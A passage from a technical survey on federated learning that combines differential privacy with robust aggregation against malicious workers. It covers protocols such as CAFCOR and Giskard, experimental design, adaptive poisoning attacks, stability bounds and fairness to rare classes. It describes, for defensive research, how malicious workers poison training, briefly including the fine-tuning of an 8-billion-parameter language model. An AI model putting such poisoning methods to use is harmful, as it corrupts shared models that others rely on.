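Allouah and colleagues tested CAFCOR with 100 workers on handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST). The malicious workers used the ALIE attack, and the honest workers had similar data. With five malicious workers that kept their seeds secret, CAFCOR reached 83% accuracy on digits and 72% on clothing, the same as training under central DP with no attackers. When the five revealed their seeds, accuracy fell by 8 points on digits and barely changed on clothing. With ten malicious workers, accuracy was slightly lower when they kept their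 seeds secret and clearly lower when they revealed them, especially on digits. Even then, CAFCOR was much more accurate than local DP without attackers.

The worker-level budgets in these runs were large. Even the smallest, ε = 26.4, allows one worker's data to make an outcome up to about 290 billion times as likely. The results show that cancelling noise gives better accuracy than local noise at equal ε, but they provide little evidence about accuracy at budgets that offer strong formal protection.

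### Partners who collude or drop out

A malicious worker that gives its seeds to the server lets the server subtract the noise that worker shared with everyone else. The privacy theorem allows for this. If q of the f malicious workers collude, the noise must satisfy

[(n − q)σ_cor² + σ_ind²] / [1 + σ_cor²/((f − q)σ_cor² + σ_ind²)] ≥ 16C²T·ln(1/δ)/ε².

If at least one malicious worker keeps its seeds secret, the workers can leave out their individual noise uᵢ, because the noise they share with that worker still protects them. If all f malicious workers collude and σ_ind is zero, the denominator becomes infinite and the guarantee disappears. The server can then remove the noise that honest workers share with malicious ones, and the rest cancels among the honest workers, so the server learns the honest workers' exact sum. A designer should therefore always include some individual noise.

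With that noise in place, underestimating the number of colluding workers has a limited effect on privacy. If the designer sets both variances for 10 colluding workers out of 100 but 30 collude, the same formula gives an ε about 13% higher.

If a hospital loses its connection and drops out, the noise it shared with the others no longer cancels and stays in the average. Privacy doesn't suffer, but accuracy falls as it would with a malicious worker. Because of the running averages, the unmatched noise fades only over the following rounds. A designer should count expected dropouts as part of f.

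*Privacy-Preserving Federated Averaging with Byzantine Aggregators in Asynchronous Networks* (Del Pozzo, Desreumaux and colleagues, 2026) describes how a 2017 secure aggregation protocol by Bonawitz and colleagues handles dropouts. Each worker gives the others shares of its secrets, so the server can reconstruct a missing worker's random numbers and remove them. CAFCOR could use this method, but revealing a missing worker's seeds removes noise that protects the others, just as collusion does. The designer would then have to count dropouts in q as well.

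CAFCOR also requires a lot of computation when there are many workers. A hundred workers need only 4,950 seeds, but each worker also generates 99 noise vectors per round. With 10,000 workers and a million parameters, each worker generates about 10 billion random numbers per round. CAFCOR therefore suits a group of hospitals better than a network of phones.

### Finding a median by counting

*Giskard* has no server, and it can compute a median because it never adds noise to the median itself. It searches for the median by repeatedly halving a range and counting how many workers' numbers lie at or below the midpoint. One worker can change each count by at most 1, however much its number changes.

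With the same numbers 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, and a range from 0 to 16, four of the five are at or below 8. That is a majority, so the median is at most 8. Only two are at or below 4, so the median is above 4. Three are at or below 6, so it is at most 6, and further steps narrow it down to 5. If the 5 becomes a 4, only the count for 4 changes, from 2 to 3. Giskard adds noise to every count, so an observer cannot be sure whether the true count was 2 or 3.

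The workers carry out each step together:

1. Each worker compares its own number with the midpoint and splits the answer, 0 or 1, into secret shares for a small committee of other workers.
2. The committee checks that each answer really is 0 or 1 and replaces any other value with 0, so a malicious worker can change the count by at most 1.
3. Committees add up the answers and pass the totals, still in shares, up a tree to a root committee.
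4. The root committee adds jointly generated noise, reveals only the noisy count and sends the next midpoint back down the tree.

The workers do this for all model parameters in parallel. The protocol is secure if fewer than a quarter of the workers are malicious.

The paper compares this with local DP at equal ε on images of handwritten characters (EMNIST), with 11,850 workers, 24% of them malicious, and data that differed moderately between workers. Under local DP, workers added noise before the server aggregated their updates with either the median or CAF. Giskard had the highest accuracy in 11 of 12 combinations of four attacks and three privacy budgets. When attackers reversed their updates, its accuracy stayed near 91% at every budget, about 56 points above both alternatives at ε = 10 and 3 points above them at ε = 100. Under the FOE attack at ε = 100, Giskard reached 63.1%, while local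 DP reached 16.0% with CAF and 10% with the median.

This is good evidence for adding noise last, since CAF is the better filter without noise. In a separate test without privacy, where 25 of 100 workers were malicious and the workers held very different data, Giskard's median reached 18% accuracy on digits under FOE and CAF reached 97%. With moderately different data, the median reached 96% and CAF 99%. The median itself would still be a concern when workers hold very different data.

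The EMNIST experiment ran the noise and the median without cryptography. Cryptography would have required a very large amount of communication. By the paper's estimates, when 10% of workers are malicious, finding the median for a single parameter in ten steps requires the busiest worker to send and receive 392 GB with 1,000 workers and 1.99 TB with a million. Transferring 392 GB over a connection of one gigabit per second takes about 52 minutes. Traffic grows in proportion to the number of parameters, so at that speed one round for a model with 10,000 parameters would take about a year. Jointly generating the noise accounts for 89.5% of the busiest worker's traffic in the million-worker case, so a more efficient way to generate it would help more than a more efficient filter.

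With a million workers, 1% of them malicious, the busiest worker in the tree handles 722 times less data than in a design where one committee does everything.

Large models also need a lot of noise. A worker can change every count for every parameter in every round, so the privacy budget has to cover all of them. For 10,000 parameters, 100 rounds, ten steps, ε = 10 and δ = 0.00001, the theorem requires noise with a standard deviation of about 1,800 in each count. This noise can mislead the search much as 1,800 extra attackers would. For a million parameters, the standard deviation is about 18,000, more than the number of workers in the EMNIST test, so a model of that size would need perhaps a million workers.

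### Servers that are themselves malicious

CAFCOR relies on a server that follows the protocol, and DP-BREM+ protects privacy against a malicious server but cannot stop it from halting training. Del Pozzo and colleagues replace the single server with several, of which fewer than a third may be malicious in any way, including stopping or sending out a false model. In each round:

1. A public function assigns the workers at random to equal clusters, one for each server, and reshuffles them every round so that nobody stays with a malicious server.
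2. Each worker clips its update, adds a small share of noise and hides the result under a random mask. It sends the masked update to its cluster's server, along with encrypted shares of the mask for all the servers.
3. The cluster's server picks a fixed number of updates, for example 32, and favours workers it has used least often. The other servers add up their shares of the 32 masks, which lets the cluster's server unmask the sum.
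4. The servers exchange the cluster sums, average them, and check and sign the new model before workers accept it.

A malicious server could ask for two sums that differ in one worker and subtract them to expose that worker's update. The protocol prevents this by requiring many servers to help unmask each sum, while each honest server helps with only one sum per cluster. With four servers, one of them malicious, unmasking a sum takes three servers, so at least two must be honest. Two different sums would therefore need four honest servers, and there are only three.

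This protection needs extra noise because each server keeps its own record of which workers it has included. The worst-case number of times one worker's update enters the model therefore grows with the number of servers, and so does the noise variance. With 1,000 workers, of whom up to 249 may crash, 200 rounds and 32 updates per cluster, the formula allows each worker about 10 appearances with one server, 38 with four and 67 with seven. This makes each worker's noise twice as large with four servers as with one, and 2.6 times as large with seven. Averaging the cluster sums removes part of the noise, but a single trusted server that combined the same 96 updates per round as the four-server system would need only about half as much noise in the result. In the experiments, accuracy fell when the system was set to tolerate one malicious server and fell further when it was set to tolerate two.

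The protocol handles slow and missing workers well, because no worker's mask depends on another worker. In one test without privacy noise, the fast half of the workers held only the digits 0 to 4 and the slow half only 5 to 9. The model reached about 50% accuracy when the server used whichever updates arrived first, and 98% with the rule that favours rarely used workers.

However, it assumes that workers may be curious or go offline but are otherwise honest, so it has no defence against poisoned updates. Applying a robust rule to the cluster sums would not help much. A median, for example, needs most of its inputs to be honest, but if 10% of workers are malicious, only about 3% of clusters of 32 contain no malicious workers.

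## Measuring the combined effect on accuracy

Most papers on combined defences report too few training runs to show how much the combination reduces accuracy. If a system reaches 60% accuracy under attack and an undefended one reaches 90% without an attack, the 30-point gap may come from the privacy noise, the robust rule, the attackers or interactions among them. Separating these causes takes eight runs: no defence, robust aggregation alone, differential privacy alone and both together, each with and without an attack.

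### The eight runs

The accuracies in this table are invented. The last column gives the question that stays open if an experimenter skips the run.

| Run | Accuracy | What stays unknown without it |
|---|---|---|
| No defence, no attack | 90% | How much accuracy there was to lose |
| Robust rule, no attack | 88% | What the rule costs when everyone is honest |
| DP, no attack | 85% | The ordinary price of privacy |
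| Both, no attack | 80% | Whether the defences interfere without any attacker |
| No defence, attack | 40% | Whether the attack does any harm |
| Robust rule, attack | 82% | Whether the rule would have failed even without noise |
| DP, attack | 42% | Whether clipping and noise already stop the attack |
| Both, attack | 60% | What the finished system delivers |

The interaction cost defined earlier is a difference of differences. With A₀, A_R, A_P and A_B for the accuracy with neither defence, the robust rule, DP and both, it equals

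(A_R − A_B) − (A₀ − A_P).

The first bracket is the accuracy lost to noise when the server uses the robust rule, and the second is the loss when it averages. In the four runs without an attack, noise lowers accuracy by 8 points with the rule and 5 with averaging, so the interaction is 3 points. Under attack, noise lowers accuracy by 22 points with the rule but raises it by 2 with averaging, so the interaction is 24 points, 21 more than without an attack.

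Few papers test all eight combinations of privacy noise, robust aggregation and attack, each present or absent. Guerraoui and colleagues ran four in their 2021 phishing experiment, using plain averaging in the runs without an attack and MDA in the runs with one. Because the aggregation rule and the attack changed together, the results can't show whether MDA would have performed badly on noisy updates from honest workers. The number of honest workers also changed, from 11 without an attack to six with one, and the noise left in an average of six updates is about 35% larger than in an average of 11. A run with only the six honest workers and no attack would have measured that effect.

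Li and colleagues tested their six filters on handwritten digits without any attackers. DeepSight and Krum matched the accuracy of plain averaging at every privacy budget, and the other four filters lost a little. The ranking was the same with and without DP. When workers are honest and have similar data, as in this test, the extra accuracy loss from combining a filter with DP, beyond what each causes alone, can therefore be close to zero.

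Accuracy cannot fall much below the level of guessing, and this distorts the formula. In *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness*, test accuracy with two or three malicious workers stayed between 8.9% and 9.7% at three noise levels, the highest four times the lowest. Guessing among ten classes gives 10%, so these runs can't be used to measure the effect of noise. With one malicious worker, reducing the noise from the highest level to the lowest raised accuracy from 10.4% to 16.0%.

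When the combined run is no better than random guessing, the defences can even appear to help each other. Suppose guessing gives 10% accuracy, DP alone lowers accuracy from 90% to 40%, and the robust rule alone lowers it to 45%. The separate losses add up to 95 points, but a combined run at 10% loses only 80, so the interaction cost is −15 points. The experimenter should choose settings at which each defence alone leaves the model well above guessing.

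### Working through the banking and health study

In Nayak's study, the four runs under attack showed that differential privacy (DP) reduced the trimmed mean's accuracy gain by 0.102. DP also reduced the trimmed mean's gain in F1 score from 0.363 to 0.095.

With precision for the share of alarms that are right and recall for the share of rare cases found, the formula for F1 is

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall).

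F1 is low whenever precision or recall is low. Nayak's test set has 2,400 cases, of which about 720 belong to the rare class, so each model's accuracy and F1 together determine roughly how many rare cases it found. The false alarm counts below could be off by a few dozen because the 30% share of rare cases is rounded.

| Training run | F1 | Rare cases found (of about 720) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
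| No attack, no defence | 0.722 | 495 | 155 |
| Attack, no defence | 0.030 | 12 | 65 |
| Attack, DP alone | 0.024 | 10 | 100 |
| Attack, trimmed mean alone | 0.393 | 180 | 20 |
| Attack, both | 0.119 | 55 | 175 |

With the trimmed mean alone, about nine in ten of the cases flagged as rare were actually rare, but with both defences only about one in four were. That is no better than picking cases at random, since 30% of all cases are rare. Nayak presents the fourfold rise in F1 over plain averaging as the clearest benefit of the combination, but a model that flagged a random tenth of the cases would have an F1 of 0.15, and one that flagged every case would have an F1 of 0.46. The average loss was also worse with both defences, at 1.03, compared with 0.50 for the trimmed mean alone and 0.61 for a model that gives every case a 30% chance of being rare.

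The study gives clean-run figures only for training without defences. A chart of accuracy against the share of malicious workers suggests that the trimmed mean alone stays near that level when nobody attacks. There is no clean run with DP alone or with both defences, which makes the headline result harder to interpret. The attack alone had already pushed accuracy below the level of always guessing the most common class, so noise could lower it little further. That may be why noise reduced accuracy by only 0.014 without the trimmed mean. If the same noise would also have ruined a model trained by honest workers, most of the 0.102 is a floor effect and is weak evidence of how trimming and noise interact. A clean run with DP alone would test this.

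The undefended result also depends heavily on the share of attackers, because each malicious worker cancels two honest ones. If honest updates roughly agree, 15 honest and 5 malicious workers give a sum of 15 − 10 = 5 updates, so the model still learns, but at a quarter of the normal speed. With 13 honest and 7 malicious workers, the sum is 13 − 14 = −1, and the model moves in the wrong direction. This fits Nayak's chart, in which the accuracy of plain averaging falls to 0.32 at a 35% malicious share.

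### Standard attacks and attackers who adapt

Most tests use the attacks already described: random or reversed updates, flipped labels, ALIE and FOE (which some papers call inner-product manipulation). Some add a mimic attack, in which all malicious workers copy one honest worker. This gives that worker's data extra weight without making any update look unusual.

Testing only one attack can make an aggregation rule look more robust than it is, because a rule can do well against one attack and fail against another. *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* tested four attacks with 1,000 workers, 250 of them malicious, where each worker held images of only two digits. Without privacy noise or server momentum, the coordinate-wise median reached 69% accuracy when attackers reversed the honest average and 19% when they mimicked an honest worker.

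Testing against a fixed attack especially overstates the robustness of a private system, because an attack tuned on noise-free updates is too weak once the noise is added. In the earlier example with a hundred workers, the honest numbers have a standard deviation of 1 without noise and about 10 with it. Suppose the server uses a trimmed mean that drops the ten highest and ten lowest values, and each of the ten attackers sends a value 1.5 standard deviations above the true mean.

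| Attack | Shift of the trimmed mean |
|---|---|
| No noise, attackers send 1.5 | 0.18 |
| Noise, attackers still send 1.5 | 0.19 |
| Noise, attackers rescale to 15 | 1.8 |

Attackers who know the noise level, which DP systems usually publish, can do ten times the damage. An experimenter who reuses the first attack unchanged would miss this and conclude that noise does not weaken the trimmed mean.

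Experiments with trained models show a similar gap. Wang, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy*, trained models on 20 workers that added their own noise. On images of clothing, with three malicious workers and Multi-Krum as the robust rule, four attacks not adapted to the rule left the error rate between 22% and 31%, compared with 22% without an attack. An attack adapted to Multi-Krum pushed the error above 60% with three malicious workers and close to 80% with four, although the server had set the rule to tolerate eight. Against the trimmed mean, the adapted attack raised the error rate to as much as 90% on handwritten digits with three malicious workers.

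Wang and colleagues assume that these adaptive attackers can read every honest worker's noisy update before sending their own. Real attackers may not be able to, because encrypted connections would force them to estimate those updates. The results are therefore closer to a worst case than to a forecast.

This weakness is common across research on poisoning defences. Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding FL Defenses*, surveyed 50 papers and found that about 40% relied on simplistic attacks. They re-tested three defences and concluded that relying on such attacks creates a false sense of security. For untargeted poisoning, they recommend attacks that search each round for the largest change that still passes the server's rule, rather than ones that push in a fixed direction.

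The strongest attack on a plain average may be weak against a trimmed mean, so a tester who wants worst-case accuracy should search for the strongest attack separately in each of the four attacked runs. Using the same attack in all four measures only how noise changes the rule's response to that attack. Results are easier to interpret when a paper reports both measurements.

Recording what the filter removed also helps. Li and colleagues measure a retention rate, the share of submitted updates that survive filtering, separately for honest and malicious workers. When two malicious workers out of 30 added the required noise, the FLShield filter kept 34% of malicious updates and 41% of honest ones, so it was discarding updates almost regardless of who sent them. When six attackers skipped the noise, Krum kept 98% of their updates and only 42% of the honest ones, because updates without noise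 lie close together. Accuracy stayed around 90% in both cases, so neither problem could have been detected from accuracy alone.

### Why published figures are hard to compare

The same symbol ε covers very different promises in the studies discussed here.

| Study | Stated ε | What it protects | Who adds the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guerraoui and colleagues | Below 1 | One record, in one round | Workers |
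| Nayak | About 9 | A whole worker, counted as if it joined one round in 20 | Workers |
| Wang and colleagues | 13 or 85 | One record, over the whole run | Workers |
| Li and colleagues | 5 or 20 | One record | Workers |
| *Giskard* | 10 or 100, among others | A whole worker | Workers jointly, after the counting step |

Recalculating ε over every training round can change it greatly. Exact accounting for all 60 of Nayak's rounds gives an ε of about 900 against a server that keeps every update. Wang and colleagues also test a protocol with ε = 0.75, but it randomises each parameter separately, and 0.75 is the budget for one parameter in one round. Simple addition over its 50 rounds gives 37.5 for a single parameter, so the 0.75 isn't directly comparable with their other ε of 13.

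Some papers avoid ε. *Beyond Trade-offs* (2025), which tests the trimmed mean on colour photographs under six attacks, instead reports the noise multiplier, the ratio of the noise to the clipping length, on the grounds that ε depends on how workers sample their records. The multiplier describes the effect on accuracy well, but a reader cannot turn it into a privacy guarantee without the sampling rate and the number of rounds. At the same multiplier, a worker that samples ten times as many of its records in each round has an ε roughly ten times as large.

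Random variation between runs affects the interaction cost more than a single accuracy, because the interaction cost combines four accuracies. The trusted-server study with 1,000 workers averaged over four random seeds, and many of its accuracies had a standard deviation of about 4 points. If the seeds vary that much and the runs are independent, the interaction cost has a standard error of 2 · 4/√4 = 4 points, so the estimate is uncertain by about 8 points either way. Narrowing this to 3 points would take about 28 seeds for each accuracy. Using the same seeds and data splits for all four can reduce that number, because part of the variation then cancels. Nayak reports no repeated runs.

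Tuning can create a false interaction between the defences or hide a real one. Tuning only the combined system makes the accuracy loss from combining the defences look too small, while tuning each defence alone and reusing those settings for the combination makes it look too large. Each run needs its own search with the same number of trials, as in the digit experiments of *Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions*. A short search can favour settings that make fast early progress. *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* chose its learning rate by performance after 100 rounds and then trained for 800.

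Small datasets also hide differences between defences. Khan and colleagues found that about 30% of the papers they surveyed used only the MNIST digits, which they call intrinsically robust. Wang and colleagues tested Multi-Krum with the protocol that randomises each parameter. The combination withstood attacks on images of digits and clothing until 20% to 25% of workers were malicious. On colour photographs (CIFAR-10), it failed at about 5% with a small network and at about 10% with the larger ResNet-18.

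### Larger models

ResNet-18, with about 11 million parameters, is among the largest models in these tests that combine both defences. Wang and colleagues trained it on colour photographs at ε = 85, and its error without an attack was about 37%. They ran no tests without DP, so it is unknown how much of that error came from the noise. Li and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on the same photographs and a vision transformer on a version with 100 classes. They set ε to 20 for both because very small budgets can make accuracy collapse, and they call this a relatively weak level of privacy. So even at this size, testers have had to give up most of the formal privacy guarantee to get a usable model.

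Language models are hundreds of times larger. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) describes several parties fine-tuning LLaMA-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on medical questions. The parties clipped to a length of 5. Training stayed stable only up to a noise multiplier of 0.0001, and even that much noise clearly reduced the quality of the answers. When every parameter is trained, the noise vector has a length of about 45, nine times the clipping length. This noise still provides practically no privacy, because a single whole update with that multiplier has an ε of about 50 million.

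Fine-tuning usually reduces the size problem with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a pair of small matrices for each weight matrix it adapts. For a typical model with 7 billion parameters, adapting two weight matrices in each of 32 layers at rank 16 leaves about 8 million parameters to train. This makes the noise vector about 29 times shorter at the same noise per parameter, but 8 million parameters is still a lot for a robust rule. In the earlier example, going from one million parameters to 8 million increases the attackers' shift of the median from 27 to about 78, while the gradient still has a length of at most 1.

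LoRA also multiplies the two small matrices together, so when both carry noise, the product contains noise multiplied by noise. *Differentially Private Federated Low Rank Adaptation Beyond Fixed-Matrix* (2025) reports that training both matrices amplifies the noise, while fixing one limits what the model can learn. Its method improved on earlier ones by up to 11.5% on a general knowledge test with a 7-billion-parameter model and by up to 46% on school mathematics with a 13-billion-parameter one. *Rethinking LoRA for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning in Large Models* (2026) updates the two matrices alternately. At ε = 1, it beat the best earlier method by 16.83 points of test accuracy on an image model. Such large gains over other private methods suggest that the accuracy lost to DP in fine-tuning still depends heavily on the training method. Neither set of results covers malicious workers.

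*Safe-FedLLM* (2026) tested robust aggregation without privacy noise. It fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B with 30% malicious workers and scored how safe the model's answers were.

| Rule | Safety score, first data mixture | Safety score, second data mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 51.7 | 49.4 |
| Trimmed mean | 51.5 | 47.5 |
| Multi-Krum | 60.2 | 46.0 |

The trimmed mean did no better than averaging on either mixture, and Multi-Krum helped on one and hurt on the other. If a rule gains nothing without noise, noise has no gain to remove, and the measured interaction between the defences under attack would be near zero simply because the rule was ineffective. A test of both defences on a language model therefore needs a robust rule that works on that model by itself.

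None of these language-model experiments trains with both privacy noise and a robust rule while some workers are malicious, so the extra accuracy loss from combining the two has not been measured for fine-tuning. Some systems leave out the noise. *FedShield-LLM* (2025) combines the updates under encryption and cites the accuracy loss and unstable training that noise causes. *SafeLM* (2026) pairs encryption with a coordinate-wise median for a 7-billion-parameter model and 10 to 100 workers. Without noise, neither system produces a differentially private model.

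## Losses that average accuracy does not show

Even a complete set of eight runs gives only an average accuracy for each run. Two models with the same average can differ in how well their results carry over to new data, how often they miss rare cases and how much they reveal about the people in the training data. Malicious workers and privacy noise affect all three.

### The gap between training data and new data

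The generalisation error is the gap between a model's error on new data and its error on the training data. The formulas used earlier to estimate accuracy loss cover only the error on the training data. Researchers usually bound the generalisation error through algorithmic stability. Uniform stability is the largest expected difference in loss, on any example, between two models trained on datasets that differ in one honest record. The average generalisation error cannot exceed it, because a model that hardly depends on any one record does about as well on a new record as on one it has seen.

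Malicious workers make training less stable because they can react to what honest workers send. Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2025), in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, prove this with a construction that works even for a single parameter. Suppose the server uses SMEA, which here averages the six of ten updates with the smallest variance. Three of the six honest workers send +1 and three send −1, so their average is 0. If the four malicious workers all send 2.06, the server keeps those four and two of the +1 updates, because these six have a variance of 0.25, compared with 1 for the six honest updates. Their average is 1.71. If the malicious workers send −2.06 instead, the average is −1.71. They can choose the sign based on anything they observe, including the slight change that one record makes to an honest worker's gradient, so one record can reverse the direction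 of training.

Workers who can only corrupt their data must choose it before training starts, so they cannot react during training. For convex losses with f malicious workers out of n, Boudou and colleagues show that data poisoning adds instability of order f/(n − f). Arbitrary updates add instability of order √(f/(n − f)) when at least a third of the workers are malicious and the share is not too close to a half. With 40 malicious workers out of 100, the two expressions equal 0.67 and 0.82. With 10 out of 100, they equal 0.11 and 0.33, but at that share the proof gives only an upper bound for arbitrary updates, so the true difference could be smaller.

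The same four researchers added privacy noise in July 2026, in *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness*. Their bound on uniform stability for convex losses is, up to constants,

2γC²T · [1/((n − f)m) + √κ + √κ · (s/C) · √(1 + d/(n − f))],

where γ is the learning rate, C the maximum gradient length, s the noise per coordinate and κ the robustness coefficient. The first term is the ordinary effect of one record among all the honest ones, the second comes from the malicious workers, and the third appears only when the system has both noise and malicious workers. For 100 hospitals with 10,000 records each, 10 of them malicious, a million parameters, 1,000 rounds and ε = 1, the paper's noise formula gives s = 0.03. With SMEA, the three terms are then about 0.000001, 0.75 and 2.4. Halving ε doubles the last one.

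These numbers are useful only for comparing the terms. With a learning rate of 0.1, the factor in front is 200, which makes the whole bound about 630, far above any realistic loss.

The bound alone doesn't show that noise really makes the gap worse, since a better proof might remove the third term. The paper therefore constructs an attack that produces it:

1. The malicious workers know every honest record except one, and want to find out whether a certain worker holds it.
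2. They read that worker's noisy updates over many rounds and average them. The noise partly cancels, while the record shifts every update in the same way.
3. If the average is above a cut-off, they conclude that the record is there and push the model in one direction. Otherwise they push it in the opposite direction.
4. They push as far as SMEA allows, and SMEA allows more when noise has spread out the honest updates.

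More noise lets the attackers push harder but makes them less sure which way to push. The paper gives a formula for the chance that the record's presence changes their decision. With δ = 0.00001, if the attackers watch for half the rounds and choose the best cut-off, that chance is 93% at ε = 50, 29% at ε = 10, 3% at ε = 1 and 0.3% at ε = 0.1. While the chance is substantial, the effect of the stronger push dominates and noise widens the gap. Once the attackers can barely tell whether the record is there, the chance falls in proportion to ε. Because the loss has a maximum, a stronger push can do only limited damage, so the gap shrinks towards zero.

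Differential privacy alone guarantees this improvement, because it limits how much one record can change the output. If the loss is at most ℓ, uniform stability is at most ℓ(e^ε − 1 + δ). At ε = 0.1 this bound is about a tenth of the maximum loss, but above ε = 0.69 it exceeds the maximum and is uninformative. The paper finds that noise switches between narrowing and widening the gap where ε is comparable to √ln(1/δ), but doesn't give the constant. It concludes that practical budgets usually fall where noise widens the gap.

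The attack works only if the attackers can read individual updates, which encrypted connections would prevent, and know almost all the honest data. The proof also covers only training with SMEA, without momentum, and with gradients computed on all of a worker's data. A lower bound on stability implies a lower bound on the generalisation gap only in particular settings, one of which Boudou and colleagues identify. The result therefore establishes that noise can widen the gap under attack, but experiments are needed to find out whether it does in ordinary training.

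The experiments used seven workers with 200 records each, SMEA, and an attack that searched every round for the most damaging version of FOE. With logistic regression on artificial data and on handwritten digits (MNIST), the gap in loss grew and then shrank as the noise increased. Results varied so much between runs that this pattern was visible only after averaging over many datasets and random seeds. Models with more parameters had a larger gap under weak privacy, as the theory predicts, but the growth did not follow the predicted square root. A small neural network trained on colour photographs (CIFAR-10) showed a similar but less clear pattern.

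The next table shows accuracy on digits with one malicious worker. The values of ε come from exact accounting for Gaussian noise with δ = 0.00001.

| Noise, relative to the lowest level | Approximate ε | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39 | 82.8% | 80.1% | 2.7 |
| 8 | 2.9 | 72.6% | 70.0% | 2.6 |
| 16 | 1.4 | 54.9% | 52.7% | 2.2 |
| 32 | 0.6 | 31.2% | 30.0% | 1.2 |
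| 64 | 0.3 | 14.5% | 14.1% | 0.4 |

The gap between training and test accuracy nearly disappears at the bottom of the table because the model does almost as badly on its training data as on new data. A small gap is a good sign only if training accuracy is also high. As noise increases, training error rises and test accuracy falls throughout the table, so strong privacy does not restore the accuracy of a system under attack.

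In the table, the gap between training and test loss widens, as the theory predicts, but the gap in accuracy stays between 2 and 3 points until training fails. Accuracy is therefore the wrong measure for detecting this effect. A designer should instead compare training loss with test loss, with and without noise, averaged over several data splits.

Accuracy far below random guessing is another sign of a problem. On the artificial data, with three of the seven workers malicious, test accuracy was 0.5% at the lowest noise level and 9.7% at the highest, while guessing would give 10%. The attackers had trained the model to give wrong answers, and more noise raised accuracy only by making those answers close to random.

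### Rare classes and unusual workers

Training with differential privacy reduces accuracy more for small groups than for large ones. In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) found that a gender classifier trained this way was much less accurate on Black faces than on white ones, and that the gap was larger than in the same model trained without privacy. They found similar effects in other image tasks and in sentiment analysis, and attributed them to both gradient clipping and added noise.

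Noise affects rare classes more because they contribute less to the average gradient. If 1% of the records in a batch belong to a rare class and clipping limits each gradient to a length of 1, that class can contribute at most 0.01 to the length of the average gradient. A class with half the records can contribute up to 0.5, but the noise is the same for both. Clipping also affects rare classes more when the model gets their examples most wrong, because those examples have longer gradients and lose more of their length.

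The differential privacy guarantee itself limits what a model can learn about very small groups. Suppose a disease appears in five records, and a model trained without them would learn to recognise it with probability 1%. By group privacy, including the five records multiplies that probability by at most e^(5ε). At ε = 0.1 and a negligible δ, the probability is at most 1.65%, however good the training method. At ε = 1 the factor is 148, so the bound allows the model to learn the disease but doesn't ensure that it will.

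A robust aggregation rule designed to ignore three malicious workers also ignores three honest ones who agree with each other but differ from everyone else. Suppose ten hospitals train a model, and three of them treat a disease the others never see. For one parameter, those three send 1 and the other seven send 0. The average is 0.3, but the median is 0, and so is a trimmed mean that drops the three highest and three lowest values.

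Filters based on loss have the same difficulty. *FedPCA* (2025) reports that workers with rare data and workers with wrong labels both have higher losses than the rest. Methods designed for fairness give more weight to high-loss workers, including the mislabelled ones. Adding a robust method corrects this but also reduces the weight of workers with rare data. *Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025) argues more generally that privacy and robustness defences are not neutral, and that aggregation can undervalue or exclude workers with minority data.

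The two harms may not reinforce each other. In the example with ten hospitals, if each worker adds noise with a standard deviation of 1, the median rises from 0 to about 0.28 on average, close to the true average of 0.3. This happens because the noise mixes the two groups, so the three hospitals now shift the middle of the list. However, the median's random error is then about 0.4, so a single round gives little information about the disease. If the errors cancel over many rounds, the noise may help the three hospitals.

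Few studies measure how well models perform on rare groups with both defences in use. One is Nayak's synthetic test, in which noise cut the trimmed mean's F1 score on the rarer class from 0.393 to 0.119. The most direct is *Privacy, Robustness, and Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Intrusion Detection* (Tory, Ali and colleagues, 2026), in which ten workers trained a model to detect nine categories of network attack. The server combined their noisy updates with a coordinate-wise median. Some workers flipped their labels or sent corrupted updates.

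Without an attack on the training, the overall F1 score fell from 0.95 without privacy to 0.74 at ε = 1. The researchers also divided the detection rate of the worst-detected category by that of the best, so that 1 would mean equal treatment. Their results for a standard network were:

| Behaviour of malicious workers | No privacy | ε = 3 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None malicious | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.20 |
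| 40% flip labels | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| 40% send corrupted updates | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.20 |

Privacy made detection much less equal across categories. Tory and colleagues write that malicious workers reduced fairness further, but in every row the ratio is at least as high with malicious workers as without them. This does not show that attacks help rare classes, because the ratio can also rise when detection of the best-detected category gets worse.

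The worst category, "Worms", has only five examples, so these ratios are unreliable. At ε = 1 the model detected one of the five (20%), but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 70%. The increase from 0.20 to 0.41 under label flipping is about what one more detected worm would produce. The 52.5% detection rate for "Shellcode" at ε = 1 is steadier because that category has 80 examples.

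Much of the apparent harm in Tory and colleagues' first experiments came from using the same learning rate at every privacy level. At ε = 1, the overall F1 score was 0.007 and the model missed nearly all the rare categories. Lowering the learning rate as the noise grew raised the score to 0.74, although the rare categories still lagged. Comparisons of groups across privacy levels therefore need separate tuning at each level, or a badly trained model will look unfair.

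The study can't separate the effect of the median from that of the noise, because every run that measured fairness used the median. With a run that used noise and plain averaging, one could calculate the interaction cost for each category, using the same formula as for overall accuracy. The workers also had similar data, with rare attacks spread evenly among them. If only one or two workers saw a rare attack, the median would probably remove more of its signal. Tory and colleagues expect this but did not test it.

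Designers can check for these losses by reporting the detection rate for every class, and for every worker where possible, with the number of test examples behind each rate. The warning sign is a rare class whose rate drops sharply while overall accuracy barely changes. Estimating a detection rate near 80% to within 5 points takes about 250 examples of that class. If a class has fewer, the designer should collect more or treat the rate as unknown.

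### Poisoning that exposes other people's records

In the stability attack, malicious workers use leaked information to do more damage. They can also damage the model to make it leak more. Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues (2022) showed in *Truth Serum* that adding a few poisoned records to a training set can reveal whether someone else's record is in it.

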